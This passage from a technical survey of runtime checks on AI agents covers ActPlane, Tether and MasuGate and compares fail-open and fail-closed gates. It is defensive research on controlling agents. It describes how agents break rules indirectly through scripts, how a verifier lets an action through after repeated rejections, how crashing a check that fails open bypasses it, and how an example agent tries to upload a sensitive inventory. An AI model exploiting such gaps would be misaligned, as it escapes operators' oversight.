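| What the policy depends on | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| The order of events or the flow of data | 16% |

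ActPlane addresses the 607 policies in the last two rows. A model wrote rules that compiled for all of them, at about three cents each. But 66% of the clauses in those rules only notify the agent, so ActPlane can express all 607 policies but does not necessarily prevent violations of them.

Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 of the policies on 190 simulated coding runs, of which 114 contained a violation. A model judged a run correct if the agent corrected a violation or finished permitted work without wrongful interference. ActPlane scored 75.8%, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% for three systems that check tool calls. Most of the gap came from violations inside scripts and other files. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, so the size of the overall gap depends on how many indirect violations the team included.

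Unlike the customer-service studies, the experiment also compared the same kernel engine with and without explanations. The engine detected about three-quarters of the violations either way. Agents complied in 97.7% of the detected cases when they received an explanation, but in only 31.4% when they received a bare denial. However, ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 permitted runs when it gave explanations and only one when it didn't, probably because agents also obeyed the explanations of faulty rules.

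With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these tests, so the results exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

### Running a command before accepting its effects

Some commands are hard to judge in advance because their effects depend on the state of the system when they run. *Tether*, by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), therefore runs each command first and then decides whether to keep its effects.

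1. The command runs in a temporary layer over the file system. It can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records its system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these events into a short list of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one".
4. A policy program checks the actions. If it allows them, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

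In the team's example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into the same file, and then proposes the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because adding the inventory made the report sensitive. A rule that checked only the command would treat the two uploads alike.

The proxy has to decide on each request while the command is still running, since the command may need the reply. If a later part of the command breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Tether also has to infer how data moved inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the contents of the first as having passed to the second. This avoids missing a flow it has traced, but it can block actions that break no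 rule.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved several general properties, including that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal and that a refused action leaves the record of sensitive files unchanged. The proofs start from the translated list of actions, so they don't rule out that the translation missed an upload. The team tests the translation by moving data through randomly chosen combinations of programs and system calls and comparing Tether's decision with the expected one.

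On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every in-scope attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. An attack was in scope only if Tether could trace all the actions involved, which excludes attacks through databases and background services. Attacks that break no rule about data flow or access, such as writing harmful code in a file the agent may edit, were also out of scope.

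| | Check in the harness | ActPlane | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides | Before the tool call | At each system event | After a trial run, and before each network request |
| What it handles best | Business rules, such as who may cancel a booking | Commands, files and connections, including those inside scripts | Data that moves through several files and commands |
| What it misses | Effects inside a permitted tool | The contents of files and the business meaning of an action | Effects in services it can't trace |
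| Added cost | Microseconds to about a millisecond for a rule | 1.9% to 8.4% of running time | A temporary layer and tracing for every command |

An airline would gain little from moving its cancellation rule into the kernel. But a programming agent with a shell needs checks both in the harness, where the user's request is available, and in the operating system, where the command's effects can be observed.

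### Two agents, one remaining budget

Two agents can break a rule together even if every action passes through a correct check. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each try to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team's spending |
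|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check reads 9 and allows 1 more | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check reads 9 and allows 1 more | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfers 1 | 11 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but by step 4 the total used to approve B was out of date. The database detects no conflict between the transfers because they come from different accounts. Any gate that reads a record and then calls a separate tool has the same gap, including one that enforces the daily cap on transfers described earlier.

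Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, closes the gap by treating the check and the transfer as one transaction:

```
on transfer(team, amount), as one transaction:
    lock the team's budget
    s = the team's spending in the last 24 hours
    refuse if s + amount > 10
    make the transfer and add amount to the spending
    unlock the budget
```

Agent B must now wait until A's transfer is complete. B's check then reads 10 and rejects the action. Peng and Wu define the goal as policy-state serializability, which means that the outcome must match one in which the operations ran one at a time and each allowed action complied with the policy immediately before it took effect.

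MasuGate keeps the policy in a separate file, so an administrator can change the limit without rewriting the transfer tool. The tool's developer declares which records each action reads and changes, and MasuGate locks only those, so another team's transfers can go ahead in the meantime.

In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget that covered only 50, a policy engine that received the spending total along with each request let about 81 through, while MasuGate let through exactly 50. When each transfer took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86 a second across 16 budgets, compared with 53 for a single global lock. When transfers took almost no time, the single lock was slightly faster.

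Human approval lengthens the gap. If a supervisor takes an hour to approve A's transfer, B may spend the last credit in the meantime. MasuGate can recheck the budget after the approval, which prevents overspending but may invalidate the approval. It can also reserve A's credit while the supervisor decides. In a test where other agents competed for the same budgets, rechecking invalidated every pending approval, while reservations preserved them all. Reservations need an expiry time because an unresolved one ties up money.

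Peng and Wu tested the mechanism on scripted workloads with frequent conflicts, so the results show that it works but not how often real agents overspend. The guarantee fails if someone changes the budget through another program, or if a developer forgets to declare a record that the policy depends on. It also doesn't cover an outside payment service, which can't take part in the airline's database transaction. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money before contacting such a service and settling the reservation once the outcome is known, but they haven't built this.

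### When the check itself fails

A check may crash, time out or lose its connection to the database. A system fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it blocks it. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open when they crash. In the system of Sah and colleagues, a rejected action can get through even when the verifier is working, because the harness executes an action after three rejections in a turn.

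Failing open keeps the service running when the check breaks, but it silently removes the protection, and anyone who can crash the check can bypass it. Failing closed turns the same fault into an outage. The better choice depends on whether the operator can repair the effects of unchecked actions or those of an outage.

| Action | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, deleting, publishing or emailing | Refuse | Nobody can reliably undo it |
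| Reading confidential records | Refuse | The agent can't unread them |
| Reading public information, or editing a draft that the harness can restore | Allow and log | A mistake costs little |
| Continuing after the loop detector crashes | Allow | The budget still limits the run |
| Continuing after the budget counter crashes | Stop | Nothing else limits the run |
| Transferring the customer to a person | Allow | Refusing would leave her without help |

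SoundGate fails closed. When *Stop Means Stop* tested it by killing the gate mid-session, the wrapper refused the next action. After a restart, the gate read its log and still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. If the last entry is incomplete, the gate skips it, which is safe because the gate confirms an action only after its entry is on disk. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate won't start until someone repairs the log, because that entry might have recorded a cancellation.

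A held action also needs a time limit, because the approver may never answer. SoundGate can run with a separate timer that rejects the action when the limit expires, and an approval that arrives later has no effect. If the timer crashes, the action stays on hold, which is inconvenient but safe.

Failing closed can also prevent a legitimate action. Suppose the gate releases refund R91, but the connection breaks before the wrapper receives the answer. When the wrapper tries again, the gate refuses the request as a duplicate because it has the same key, and the customer doesn't get her money. The gate guarantees only that the refund happens at most once. As after a stopped run, someone has to look up R91 before issuing a new refund under a new key.

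The refusal message also has to distinguish a failed check from a forbidden action, or the agent may tell the customer that she isn't entitled to a refund.
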